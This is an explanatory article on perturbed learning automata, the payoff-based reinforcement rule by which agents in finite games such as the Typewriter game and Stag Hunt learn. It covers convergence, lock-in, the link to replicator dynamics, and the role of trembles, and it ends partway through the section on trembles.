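# Perturbed learning automata: learning from one's own payoffs in finite games

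## What are perturbed learning automata, and what problem do they address?

A perturbed learning automaton (PLA) is a rule by which an agent learns to choose from a fixed, finite list of actions, using only the rewards from its own choices. The agent keeps a probability for each action. After each choice it raises the probability of that action, and it does so by more when the reward is larger. Once in a while it ignores these probabilities and picks an action at random. The agent can be a person in an economic model, a sensor in a network or a process on a computer. Most research on the rule studies many agents following it at once, when each agent's reward depends on what all of them do.

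### Six nodes build a network

Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, simulated a case of this kind. Six nodes are arranged in a ring, and each can open a one-way link from its left neighbour, its right neighbour, both or neither. In every round, a node earns one point for each other node whose information reaches it through one or more links, and loses half a point for each link it has opened.

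Suppose node 1 opens a link from node 2. If node 2 has a link from node 3, node 3 from node 4, and so on round the ring, then node 1 receives information from all five others and earns 4.5. If node 2 has opened no link, the same choice earns node 1 only 0.5. Node 1 observes only its own reward, not the links the others opened, what they earned, or the formula that produced the reward.

Learning under these conditions is called payoff-based learning. Each agent observes only its own actions and rewards. This restriction is useful in engineering because a central planner would have to collect the state of the whole system and search every combination of choices. Six nodes with four options each already have 4,096 combinations. Load balancing has the same structure, since a job's speed on a machine depends on how many other jobs have picked that machine.

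### The games and their equilibria

Game theory's standard model of such situations is the finite strategic-form game. It consists of agents numbered 1 to n, a finite set of actions A_i for each agent i, and a reward function u_i for each agent (economists say "payoff" or "utility"). An action profile α lists one action for each agent, and u_i(α) is what agent i earns when the agents play that profile. The agents play the same game repeatedly.

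An agent's strategy, x_i, is a probability distribution over its own actions. With two actions, x_i = (0.7, 0.3) means the agent plays the first action seven times in ten on average. A strategy is pure if it puts probability one on a single action and mixed otherwise.

Two small games show much of what can happen. In each table, one agent chooses the row and the other the column, and the row agent's reward is listed first.

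**Typewriter game**

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

**Stag Hunt**

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

The Typewriter game is named after the choice between rival keyboard layouts. Both typists gain by using the same layout, and one layout is better. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, uses a version in which every reward is lower by one. This leaves every comparison between actions unchanged but affects learning, because the size of each update depends on the reward. The Stag Hunt comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag (action A) only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

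A better reply is a change of action that strictly raises an agent's own reward while the other agents keep their actions fixed. At the mismatch (A, B) in the Typewriter game, the row agent can raise its reward from 2 to 3 by switching to B, and the column agent can raise its reward from 2 to 4 by switching to A. A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile from which no agent has a better reply. Both games have two pure Nash equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B).

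Each game also has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomise and neither can raise its expected reward by changing its probabilities. Each agent must then expect the same reward from A as from B, given the other's probabilities. This happens when each agent plays A with probability 1/3 in the Typewriter game and 3/5 in the Stag Hunt (own calculation). Each agent's expected reward is then about 2.67 in the Typewriter game and 3.4 in the Stag Hunt, less than it would get at the worse of the game's pure equilibria. In the Typewriter game, the agents would choose different actions in four rounds out of nine on average. A designer who wants agents to coordinate would therefore prefer a pure equilibrium.

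It also matters which equilibrium the agents reach. A profile is Pareto efficient if no other profile gives every agent more, and in both games (A, A) is the efficient equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt it is also the riskier one. An agent at (A, A) drops from 5 to 1 if its partner switches to B, whereas an agent at (B, B) drops only from 4 to 3 if its partner switches to A. Against a partner who plays A or B with equal probability, A earns 3 on average and B earns 3.5. Game theorists call (B, B) the risk-dominant equilibrium for this reason, and Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, points out that agents who follow the PLA rule may end up there. In the Typewriter game, (A, A) is both efficient and risk-dominant.

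The theorems about PLA hold for particular classes of game, and three classes come up repeatedly. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games in 1996. In such a game a single function Φ of the action profile tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action:

Φ(α_i′, α_−i) − Φ(α_i, α_−i) = u_i(α_i′, α_−i) − u_i(α_i, α_−i),

where α_−i stands for the actions of everyone except agent i. The Typewriter game is a potential game with the common reward as its Φ. For the Stag Hunt, the values Φ(A, A) = 2, Φ(B, B) = 3 and 0 at both mismatches satisfy the equation (own calculation). Here the potential peaks at (B, B) although both agents earn more at (A, A), so a process that climbs the potential need not lead to the best outcome.

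Chasparis (2017) defined a coordination game as one in which an agent that switches to its best available action never makes another agent worse off. Both tables satisfy this definition. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because each agent's best action harms the other, but it is still a potential game.

Weakly acyclic games are the widest of the three classes. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, defines them through improvement paths, which are chains of better replies by one agent at a time. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every action profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. Every potential game is weakly acyclic because each better reply raises Φ, which has only finitely many values. Every chain of better replies must therefore stop, and it can stop only where no agent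 has a better reply, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

A weakly acyclic game may also contain cycles, provided that there is a way out of them. Suppose the row agent wins by matching the column agent's choice of heads or tails, the column agent wins by not matching, and a win earns 2 while a loss earns 1. Better replies then cycle forever, and there is no pure equilibrium. Suppose both agents also have a third action, C. An agent who plays C alone earns 1.5 and its partner earns 1, while two agents who both play C earn 3 each. The cycle remains, but at any point on it the losing agent can gain by moving to C, the other then gains by moving to C too, and neither wants to leave. The new game is therefore weakly acyclic, although it has no potential.

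A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the group. In Chasparis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns 3 if both play A, but the only equilibrium is (B, B), where each earns 2. Engineers aim for Nash equilibria because no agent can gain by changing its action alone, and because they can often design the rewards so that the outcomes they want are among the equilibria. When they cannot, learning to play an equilibrium does not ensure a good outcome.

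### The learning rule in words

In each round, every agent draws an action from its strategy or, with a small probability λ (the tremble rate), uniformly from all its actions. The agents play these actions, and each receives its reward. Each agent then moves its strategy toward the action it just played. The length of the move is the product of the reward, the distance between the strategy and that action, and a small constant ε (the step size).

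The agent never compares actions. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt the row agent plays A, the column agent plays B, and the row agent earns 1. It would have earned 4 by playing B, but it can't know that, and it still raises the probability of A, though by less than if it had earned 5. An action loses probability only when the agent plays a different one. Actions with higher payoffs get ahead because their probabilities rise more each time the agent plays them.

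This works as described only if rewards are positive. The positive-utility property requires u_i(α) > 0 for every agent i and every action profile α, and both tables satisfy it. The network game almost does. Chasparis counts it as a positive-utility game because a single link always adds more to a node's reward than it subtracts, but a node that opens no links earns 0 and so learns nothing from that round. Removing the option of having no links would fix this.

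One reason to use so crude a rule is that the strategy filters noisy reward measurements. A single misleading measurement shifts the probabilities only slightly and does not flip the agent's behaviour. The drawback is that each update uses only the latest reward, so the agent cannot tell whether that reward was good or bad compared with its past ones.

The main difficulty is that each agent's environment consists of other agents that are also learning. In the Stag Hunt, action A can earn an agent 5 in one round and 1 in the next because its partner switched actions, and the agent cannot tell this from bad luck. Results about one learner in a steady environment therefore do not carry over.

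### What it means to converge

An equilibrium is a state in which agents could remain, but its definition does not explain how they would reach it. On this point, Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow: "The attainment of equilibrium requires a disequilibrium process." PLA is one candidate for that process, though whether it succeeds depends partly on how one defines success.

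The more demanding meaning is that the strategies x_i converge, with probability one, to a fixed limit that is an equilibrium or very near one. Mathematicians have proved results of this type for versions of the rule in which the step size shrinks over time, though mostly for small or specially structured games.

With a constant step size and constant trembling, strategies cannot settle in this sense, because each tremble onto a different action moves the agent's strategy again. In the network simulation λ was 0.005, so at least one of the six nodes trembled in about 3% of rounds (own calculation). The weaker meaning of convergence concerns the share of rounds the process spends near a given profile as the number of rounds grows without limit, and how that share then changes as λ goes to zero. If the share for the pure equilibria tends to one, the agents still leave them occasionally, but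 ever more rarely relative to the time they spend there. Most recent results on PLA are of this kind. Such a result does not by itself bound how long the agents take to reach the equilibria, which an engineer would also want to know.

Under either meaning, the process can fail in two ways, which Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, identifies as the main difficulties. The agents may lock into a pure profile that is not an equilibrium. In the Typewriter game, for instance, both agents earn 2 at the mismatch (A, B), and each round there makes each of them more likely to repeat its action. The agents may also hover around a mixed profile without ever committing to particular actions. Trembles are a remedy for lock-in. Ruling out mixed profiles took longer, and for years the proofs required a potential function and other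 conditions that are hard to check.

### Where the rule came from

Perturbed learning automata trace back to the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin, who in the early 1960s studied very simple machines that adapt to an unknown environment. A Tsetlin automaton for two actions has 2N internal states and plays one action in half of them and the other action in the rest. A reward moves the machine deeper into its current half, while a failure moves it toward the border, and repeated failures take it across. According to the survey section *Learning Automata*, as N grows, such a machine comes arbitrarily close to the best play between two options of unknown quality.

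In 1963 Varshavski and Vorontsova described automata that adjust action probabilities. This reduced the number of states a machine needed. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, gave the field its name. One of its standard methods, the linear reward-inaction scheme, is close to PLA. The automaton shifts probability toward an action that has just succeeded and changes nothing after a failure. Unlike PLA, it has no trembles, and its basic form takes only two signals, success and failure, whereas PLA takes any positive reward.

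Economists developed similar rules to model how people with limited information behave. In 1993, W. Brian Arthur proposed agents that reinforce each action they play in proportion to its payoff, with step sizes that shrink over time. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev later used a related rule to predict how people play games in experiments. Theorists found that with some of these rules, under some combinations of rewards and step sizes, agents have a positive probability of settling permanently on an action profile that is not a Nash equilibrium.

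The control theorists Georgios Chasparis and Jeff Shamma studied the problem in an engineering context. *Distributed dynamic reinforcement of efficient outcomes in multiagent coordination* (Chasparis and Shamma, 2007) modelled each agent as a learning automaton that faces an unknown environment. Their *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement* let agents form and drop links, with random perturbations in their choices. Chasparis credits a journal article, *Distributed Dynamic Reinforcement of Efficient Outcomes in Multiagent Coordination and Network Formation* (Chasparis and Shamma, 2012), with introducing and analysing the tremble rate. The article also studied agents who weigh recent rewards against long-term ones, to steer a group toward the better of several equilibria.

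Chasparis has since carried the work on largely alone. His 2017 papers keep the step size constant, so that old experience fades and agents can adapt when conditions change, and the papers do not require a potential function. In 2018 he added an aspiration level, a running average of the agent's own rewards that serves as a benchmark for the latest reward. The most recent version, revised in August 2026, extends the guarantees to weakly acyclic games in which every reward is positive, and allows for small errors when agents measure their rewards.

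## How does an agent update its strategy after each reward?

Chasparis breaks the rule into three steps. All agents carry them out together in every round t.

1. Agent i chooses its next action, α_i(t+1), from its strategy x_i(t) with probability 1 − λ and by a tremble with probability λ.
2. The agent plays this action while the others play theirs, and it measures its own reward, u_i(α(t+1)).
3. The agent updates its strategy:

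x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + ε · u_i(α(t+1)) · [e_{α_i(t+1)} − x_i(t)].

The list e_j has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, and it represents the pure strategy of always playing action j. The bracket is the gap between the agent's current strategy and the strategy of always repeating the action it just played. The agent closes a fraction ε·u_i of that gap, where ε is the step size and u_i is the reward. With ε = 0.1 and a reward of 2, it moves one fifth of the way.

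The probability of the action just played rises from x to x + εu(1 − x), and every other probability is multiplied by 1 − εu. For example, if an agent with strategy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) plays its first action and εu = 0.2, its new strategy is (0.6, 0.24, 0.16). The probabilities still sum to one. The agent has learned nothing about how the two unplayed actions compare, so the second is still one and a half times as likely as the third.

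Trembles occur only in step 1. The agent doesn't record whether a choice was a tremble, and it applies the same update either way. With two actions and λ = 0.01, an agent whose strategy is (1, 0) still plays its second action in one round out of 200 on average, and each time it moves some probability to that action.

Step 3 yields a proper probability distribution only if ε·u_i stays between 0 and 1. The reason is easier to see when one rewrites the update as a weighted average:

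x_i(t+1) = (1 − εu_i) · x_i(t) + εu_i · e_{α_i(t+1)}.

If both weights are positive, the new strategy lies between the old one and the pure one. If εu_i exceeds 1, the agent overshoots the pure strategy. With ε = 0.3 and a reward of 5, it would go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.25, −0.25), which are not valid probabilities. If εu_i is exactly 1, the agent would jump to the pure strategy after one play and forget everything it had learned. A reward of zero changes nothing, which was the trouble with the unlinked node in the network game. A negative reward would make the agent less likely to repeat the action, but it can also produce a negative probability. If εu_i is −0.1 and the agent had given the action a probability of 0.05, the new probability is −0.045.

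Chasparis therefore assumes 0 < εu_i(α) < 1 for every agent at every action profile, so the largest reward in the game caps the step size ε, even if the agents rarely earn it. The cap is 0.25 in the Typewriter game and 0.2 in the Stag Hunt (own calculation).

### Good and bad rewards push in the same direction

If both players of the Typewriter game start at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the row agent's strategy after one round depends on the actions they both chose (own calculation).

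| Row plays | Column plays | Row's reward | Row's new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | (0.70, 0.30) |
| A | B | 2 | (0.60, 0.40) |
| B | A | 2 | (0.40, 0.60) |
| B | B | 3 | (0.35, 0.65) |

If they played (A, B), one of the two worst outcomes, the row agent's strategy is now (0.6, 0.4) and the column agent's is (0.4, 0.6). The chance that they play (A, B) again in the next round has risen from 25% to 36%, making it the most likely profile.

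The rule favors better actions only because larger rewards move the agent's strategy further. A reward of 4 moves it by 0.2 and a reward of 2 moves it by 0.1, so over many rounds the better action gains more probability when the agent plays it than it loses when the agent plays the other one.

How much a run of identical choices matters follows from the same arithmetic. Each play multiplies the gap 1 − x by 1 − εu. If the other agents also stick to their actions, the reward stays at u, and after k plays in a row the probability of the action is

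1 − (1 − εu)^k · (1 − x).

With ε = 0.1, playing an action five times in a row raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.96 if it earns 4 and to 0.84 if it earns 2. Passing 0.99 takes 8 plays in a row for the better action and 18 for the worse one (own calculation). So a poor action can also become nearly certain if the agent happens to repeat it often enough, and trembles correct this lock-in.

### The average update is the replicator equation

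Each agent draws its action at random, so the average update over all possible draws better indicates where learning is heading than any single update does. Ignoring trembles, let U_ij be agent i's expected reward from action j when the other agents draw from their current strategies. The agents draw independently, so U_ij does not depend on agent i's own draw.

With probability x_ij the agent plays j, and x_ij then rises by εU_ij(1 − x_ij) on average. With probability x_ik it plays some other action k, and x_ij then falls by εU_ik x_ij on average. Adding these up gives

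E[change in x_ij] = ε x_ij U_ij (1 − x_ij) − ε x_ij Σ_{k≠j} x_ik U_ik = ε x_ij (U_ij − ū_i),

where ū_i = Σ_k x_ik U_ik is the agent's expected reward under its present strategy. An action that earns more than this average gains probability, and one that earns less loses it. In the Typewriter example, A has an expected reward of 3 and B of 2.5, so the average is 2.75 and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The four outcomes in the table above also average out to a rise of 0.0125 in the probability of A. An agent that never compares its actions thus drifts, on average, as if it did. The drift is small next to the jumps of 0.1 to 0.2 that make it up.

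If one divides by ε and treats time as continuous, the result is

dx_ij/dt = x_ij (U_ij − ū_i).

Biologists know this as the replicator equation. For them, x_ij is the share of a population that belongs to type j, and a type spreads when its fitness is above the population's average. Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, in *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (2011), noted that the average update of the unperturbed rule coincides with the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), had already shown that a closely related learning model converges to the equation in a continuous-time limit, and they offered this as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

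Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that as the step size goes to zero, with time rescaled to match, the learning process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed finite horizon. The theorem does not cover what happens after that horizon, when the two can behave differently. In Matching Pennies, a heads-or-tails game, the replicator equation has orbits that circle forever, but agents with a constant step size eventually settle on pure strategies, as Ianni (2002) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*.

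The formula also shows in what sense an agent improves. If the other agents hold their strategies fixed, the expected change in agent i's average reward after one update is

ε Σ_j x_ij (U_ij − ū_i)²,

which is ε times the variance of the expected rewards across its actions (own calculation). This is never negative, and it is zero only when all the actions the agent still plays are equally good. Economists call a rule absolutely expedient if it has this kind of guarantee, meaning that expected reward rises from one round to the next. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, found that every absolutely expedient rule is related to the replicator equation, so the connection is not an accident of one formula. The guarantee lapses when the other agents are learning as well, because their changes can lower an agent's reward by more than its own update raises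 it.

Finally, because of the factor x_ij in front, an action with probability zero stays at zero. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) makes the same observation about economist John Cross's related model, in which an agent's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Hopkins showed in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (2002) that when agents also experiment, the expected motion becomes a perturbed form of the replicator equation.

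### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number c to all of an agent's rewards raises both U_ij and ū_i by c. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the average direction of learning, but the individual steps change.

In this example, an agent is at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, and its partner in the Typewriter game has settled on A. Action A then earns the agent 4 and action B earns 2. The table compares this case with the version Chasparis used in 2025, where every reward is lower by one, and a version where every reward is higher by four (own calculation).

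| Rewards of A and B | Probability of A after playing A | Probability of A after playing B | Average change | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.15 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.35 |

In the last row, playing B once lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.2, even though A is better than B by the same amount as before.

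A smaller step size ε does not fix this, because it shrinks the noise and the average change by the same factor. Their ratio depends on how large the difference between the rewards is compared with the rewards themselves. Over n rounds, the average change adds up in proportion to n, but the noise only in proportion to the square root of n. With a tiny step size, the average change toward A overtakes the noise after about 4 rounds in the first row, 9 in the second and 49 in the third (own calculation). Multiplying all rewards by a constant has exactly the same effect as multiplying ε by that constant.

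Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer point out that one can still analyse a game with negative rewards by considering an equivalent game in which every reward is positive. A designer can create one by adding a constant to every reward, which would also fix the network game. This doesn't change the equilibria or the average direction of the update, but a larger constant makes learning noisier, so it should be no larger than necessary. To choose it, the designer needs to know the lowest possible reward in advance.

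### How the rule differs from its ancestors

Several older rules have the same form as step 3 but differ from PLA in their step size, the rewards they allow and their lack of trembles. Chasparis compares them in his 2017 papers.

| Rule | Step size | Permitted rewards | Trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed learning automata | constant ε | positive, with εu below 1 | yes |
| Linear reward-inaction | constant | 0 or 1, or in extended forms anything from 0 to 1 | no |
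| Cross | 1 | at most 1 | no |
| Arthur | 1/(c·t^ν + u) | positive | no |
| Erev–Roth urn | 1/(V + u) | positive | no |

In Arthur's rule, c is a positive constant and the exponent ν sets how fast the step size shrinks. In the Erev–Roth rule, V is the total reward the agent has accumulated, including a positive starting amount.

Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied his rule to firms in a market. Under this rule, the reward is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes, so it cannot exceed 1. Using the rule in the Stag Hunt would therefore require dividing every reward by more than 5. Dividing by 10 gives the PLA update with ε = 0.1 and no trembles, so here ε only rescales the rewards. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) classifies Cross's rule as a learning automaton, although the rule came from economics and psychology rather than control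 theory. Unlike a linear reward-inaction automaton, which learns only from successes, a PLA agent moves its strategy in every round.

Ianni describes the Erev–Roth rule with an urn of coloured balls, one colour per action. The agent draws a ball, plays the matching action and adds one ball of that colour for each point it earns. If the urn holds 5 red and 5 blue balls, and the agent draws red and earns 2 points, red's share rises from 0.5 to 7/12, or about 0.58. With 50 balls of each colour, the same reward would raise red's share only to 52/102, or about 0.51. Each reward therefore changes the agent's strategy less as experience accumulates, which matches the finding from psychology that learning curves are steep at first and then flatten. In this rule too, rewards must be positive. Hopkins and Posch (2003) explain in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that a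 negative reward could leave the agent with a negative number of balls, making the probabilities undefined.

Arthur's version uses the same urn, but after each round the agent rescales the total number of balls to a preset size that grows with time. The step size therefore follows a schedule and does not depend on the agent's past rewards. Arthur (1993), in *On Designing Economic Agents That Behave Like Human Agents*, calibrated his algorithm on data from psychological experiments and reported that it replicated human learning to a high degree.

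PLA corresponds roughly to an urn that the agent rescales to the same size after every round. With an urn of fixed size K, a reward u moves the strategy a fraction u/(K + u) of the way toward the chosen action. This fraction is close to εu when ε = 1/K and K is large compared with the rewards. With ε = 0.01, a PLA agent behaves much like an urn that starts every round with 100 balls (own calculation).

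A growing urn, by contrast, makes an agent adapt ever more slowly. In an Erev–Roth urn that has grown to 10,000 balls, a reward of 2 moves a probability of 0.5 by only 0.0001, so an agent would take thousands of rounds to react if the game changed. Chasparis argues that urn-type step sizes make these rules much less useful for this kind of work. Shrinking steps do help in theory because they let the strategies settle, and Hopkins and Posch used them to prove that the Erev–Roth process has zero probability of converging to a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. A constant step size gives up that protection, and PLA relies on trembles instead.

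The step size also changes the average path. In the Erev–Roth rule an agent that has earned more has a fuller urn and learns more slowly, so agents in the same game learn at different speeds. To predict where the process goes, one has to correct the replicator equation by dividing each agent's motion by its average reward:

dx_ij/dt = x_ij (U_ij − ū_i) / ū_i.

This version is named after the biologist John Maynard Smith. Hopkins and Posch credit Alan Beggs, who studied the Erev–Roth rule in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, with first making the connection. Here the result about shifted rewards fails. Adding a constant raises ū_i in the denominator, which slows every agent, and slows agents with low rewards by a larger factor. Similarly, Beggs had proved convergence for two-action, two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, but Hopkins and Posch could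 not extend his proof to rescaled versions of those games, because rescaling changes the corrected replicator equation but not the standard one. With PLA, by contrast, a designer can shift the rewards without changing the average path.

### Why a stored strategy filters noisy rewards

In most engineering settings an agent measures its reward imperfectly. Chasparis models this by letting the agent observe u_i + v_i, where the error v_i can take any value up to a fixed size in either direction. He argues that the stored strategy filters out such errors because each one changes it only slightly.

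Suppose that action A truly earns 4, action B truly earns 2, and errors can be as large as 1.5. An agent could then measure 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B. If it chose the action with the better latest measurement, it would choose B, the worse action. If a PLA agent with strategy (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.01 plays A and measures 2.5, it raises the probability of A to 0.5125, instead of the 0.52 it would reach without the error. Errors in the opposite direction in other rounds will make up for the 0.0075 difference.

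In the weighted-average form of the update, each new round multiplies the contribution of all earlier rounds by 1 − εu. With a reward of u = 2 in every round, a round's influence halves after about three more rounds if the step size ε is 0.1, and after about 350 if ε is 0.001 (own calculation). A smaller step size therefore filters out noise better, but the agent takes longer to learn.

Measurement errors add little to the rule's existing noise. Even with perfect measurements, when an agent at (0.5, 0.5) chooses between rewards of 4 and 2, its probability of choosing A changes randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5ε per round. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise this to about 1.58ε, an increase of 5% (own calculation). The rule looks robust to measurement errors partly because the random choice of actions is a larger source of noise.

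Filtering works against errors that average out, but not against every bias. A sensor that reads one point too high for all actions doesn't change the average direction, because this is the same as adding a constant to every reward. If the sensor reads too high only when the agent plays B, the agent will treat B as better than it is, and averaging won't correct this. The errors must also be small enough to keep every measured reward positive, so in the Stag Hunt, where the lowest reward is 1, they must stay below 1.

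In 2017, Chasparis based the claim on Hopkins and Posch, who allow rewards to vary at random between two positive bounds. Their proofs concern the Erev–Roth rule, which has no trembles and whose steps shrink, so each error matters less than the one before. With a constant step size, later errors matter as much as earlier ones, so the older result does not automatically apply. Chasparis's 2025 paper directly addresses bounded errors under a constant step size, for the variant of the rule that adds an aspiration level.

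## Why do the agents need to tremble?

Agents that follow the update rule without trembling always end up repeating one action profile forever, and that profile need not be an equilibrium. An agent that trembles cannot get stuck this way, but it gives up some reward because it sometimes plays an action it has learned to avoid.

### Lock-in with a constant step size

Suppose the two players of the Typewriter game never tremble and have drifted toward the mismatch (A, B). The row agent now plays A with probability 0.99, the column agent plays B with probability 0.99, and ε is 0.1. The row agent earns 2 from A and would earn 3 from B. When it plays A, its probability of playing B drops from 0.01 to 0.008. When it plays B, that probability jumps to 0.307. The expected probability after one round is 0.011, so B gains on average, as the replicator equation predicts. But the whole gain comes from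 the rare rounds in which the row agent plays B, and each round of A makes them rarer, so it will most likely never play B again.

The exact probability of this follows from the update rule. Let y be the total weight an agent gives to all actions other than the one it is playing. If the other agents also stick to their actions, each repetition multiplies y by 1 − εu, so after t repetitions the agent plays the same action again with probability 1 − y(1 − εu)^t. The probability that it never changes its action is the product of these numbers over all future rounds:

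P(never changes again) = (1 − y) · (1 − y(1 − εu)) · (1 − y(1 − εu)²) · … = ∏_{t≥0} [1 − y(1 − εu)^t].

A product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can be zero. If y stayed at 0.1, for example, the product would be 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 · …, which is zero. The product is positive if the probabilities of changing add up to a finite number. Here they form a geometric series with sum y/(εu), which is finite for any positive reward. When y is small, the product is close to e^(−y/(εu)).

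With εu = 0.1 and a weight of 0.9 on the current action, the sum is exactly 1. The approximation gives 0.37, and the full product is 0.36. The table shows the probability for other cases (own calculation).

| Weight on the current action | εu = 0.2 | εu = 0.1 | εu = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.3% | 2 in 10 trillion |
| 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 61% |

A smaller step size ε makes an undecided agent much less likely to lock in at once, which gives the better action more time to get ahead. But it does not prevent lock-in, because for any ε, the probability that the agent never changes action again approaches 1 as its strategy approaches a pure strategy.

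The agents stay at an action profile forever only if every agent keeps repeating its action, so the probability of staying is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. At the mismatch with ε = 0.1, an agent that gives its current action a weight of 0.9 repeats it forever with probability of about 0.6, so two such agents both do so with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or about 36%.

Chasparis (2017) used this product to prove that lock-in has positive probability in every game with positive rewards, provided that εu stays below 1. He also proved that agents who never tremble eventually settle on some action profile with probability one. The reason is that an agent with m actions always gives at least one of them a weight of 1/m or more. By the product, the probability that the agents start repeating a profile and never stop is therefore at least some fixed positive number in every round.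 In the Typewriter game with ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.26% (own calculation). Since it holds whatever has happened before, the agents cannot avoid lock-in forever.

Where the agents settle depends partly on chance. If every action starts with some weight, they can lock into any of the four profiles of the Typewriter game, including both mismatches. Hopkins and Posch recall Arthur's finding that even a single agent, learning with a constant step size, has a positive probability of settling on any inferior action.

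### Shrinking the steps

Steps that shrink over time can prevent lock-in, because an agent whose strategy barely moves keeps trying its other actions. Whether they do depends on how fast the steps shrink and how large the rewards are.

With step size 1/(k+1) in round k, a repetition now multiplies y by 1 − u/(k+1), so after many repetitions y is roughly proportional to 1/k^u. Suppose an agent reaches round 10 with y = 0.1 and repeats its action from then on.

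- If it earns 2 in each round, then y = 9/(k(k−1)) in round k. These probabilities add up to exactly 1 over all future rounds, and the agent never changes again with probability 0.36, as in the earlier example with a constant step.
- If it earns 1 in each round, then y = 1/k. The sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + … grows without limit, the product is zero, and the agent is certain to try something else.

With this step size, lock-in therefore requires a reward above 1 (own calculation). Chasparis and colleagues considered the wider family of step sizes 1/(k^ν + 1), with 1/2 < ν ≤ 1, and proved that if all rewards exceed 1, the agents have a positive probability of playing the same profile forever. For ν = 1 this threshold cannot be lowered. For ν below 1 the steps shrink more slowly, y falls faster than any power of k, and any positive reward is enough for lock-in (own calculation).

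Their 2011 paper simulates the Typewriter game without trembling, with ν = 0.78 and every reward at least 2. The plot covers rounds 10 to 50, during which the step size falls from 0.14 to 0.045, and the agents converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. The paper calls this a typical response, but a single run proves only that it can happen, not how often it does.

The threshold of 1 depends on the unit of reward. In Arthur's rule, the step size in round n is close to 1/(nC), where C is a constant that the designer chooses. The weight y then falls like 1/n^(u/C), so an agent can lock in only if its reward exceeds C. Hopkins and Posch give the example of a game in which each agent earns 2 from one action and 1 from the other, whatever its partner does. If C is below 1, an agent can stay stuck on the action that earns 1. Martin Posch had already proved in 1997 that agents can converge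 to a wrong profile in this case. He also proved that they cannot do so in any game with two agents and two actions if C is larger than every payoff. To use this result, a designer has to know the largest payoff in advance.

The Erev–Roth urn needs no such tuning. An agent that keeps repeating an action that earns u adds u balls to its urn each round. After n rounds the step size is about 1/(nu), so the step size times the reward is about 1/n, however large the reward is. The probability of drawing another colour shrinks like 1/n, slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, so the agent is certain to draw another colour again and again.

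Even if a colour is drawn again and again, its share of the urn could still shrink to zero. Hopkins and Posch rule this out in a second step. Suppose the agents stay close to a profile at which one of them could earn more by switching to another action. Once that agent's urn holds enough balls for the better action, the reciprocal of the action's share falls on average. Since the reciprocal is never negative, it then cannot grow to infinity, so the share cannot go to zero. The result holds for any number of agents, as long as every urn starts with balls of every colour.

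According to Hopkins and Posch, several earlier papers had reached similar conclusions through a faulty argument. These papers relied on a theorem by Robin Pemantle, under which a random process does not settle at an unstable rest point because noise keeps pushing it away. The theorem requires noise in every direction, but there is none at a corner of the strategy space, where every agent gives all its probability to one action. The Typewriter mismatches are unstable under the replicator equation, but agents close to a mismatch rarely take the actions that would move them away from it.

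Agents with a constant step size can keep adapting, unlike agents with a growing urn, but they need trembles as another source of noise at the corners.

### What trembles do to a corner

An agent with m actions and tremble rate λ plays action j with probability

σ_ij = (1 − λ)x_ij + λ/m.

With two actions, each factor in the infinite product is now at most 1 − λ/2, so the product is zero and no agent plays one action forever.

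Most individual trembles still have no lasting effect. Suppose the agents are stuck at the mismatch (A, B) with pure strategies and ε = 0.1. If the column agent trembles onto A, it earns 4 and gives A a weight of 0.4. If nobody trembles again, it then has a 14% chance of playing A in every later round. If the row agent trembles onto B instead, it earns 3 and the chance that it stays with B is 4%. At the equilibrium (A, A), an agent that trembles onto B earns 2, and the chance is only 0.3% (own calculation). Trembles disturb every profile, but agents are much more likely to stay with the new action when it earns them more than the old one.

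The same difference appears in the average motion. The mean-field equation is the differential equation that follows the average update, and a rest point is a state where this average is zero. Without trembles, the mean-field equation is the replicator equation, and every corner is a rest point. With trembles, it becomes

dx_ij/dt = σ_ij U_ij − x_ij Σ_k σ_ik U_ik.

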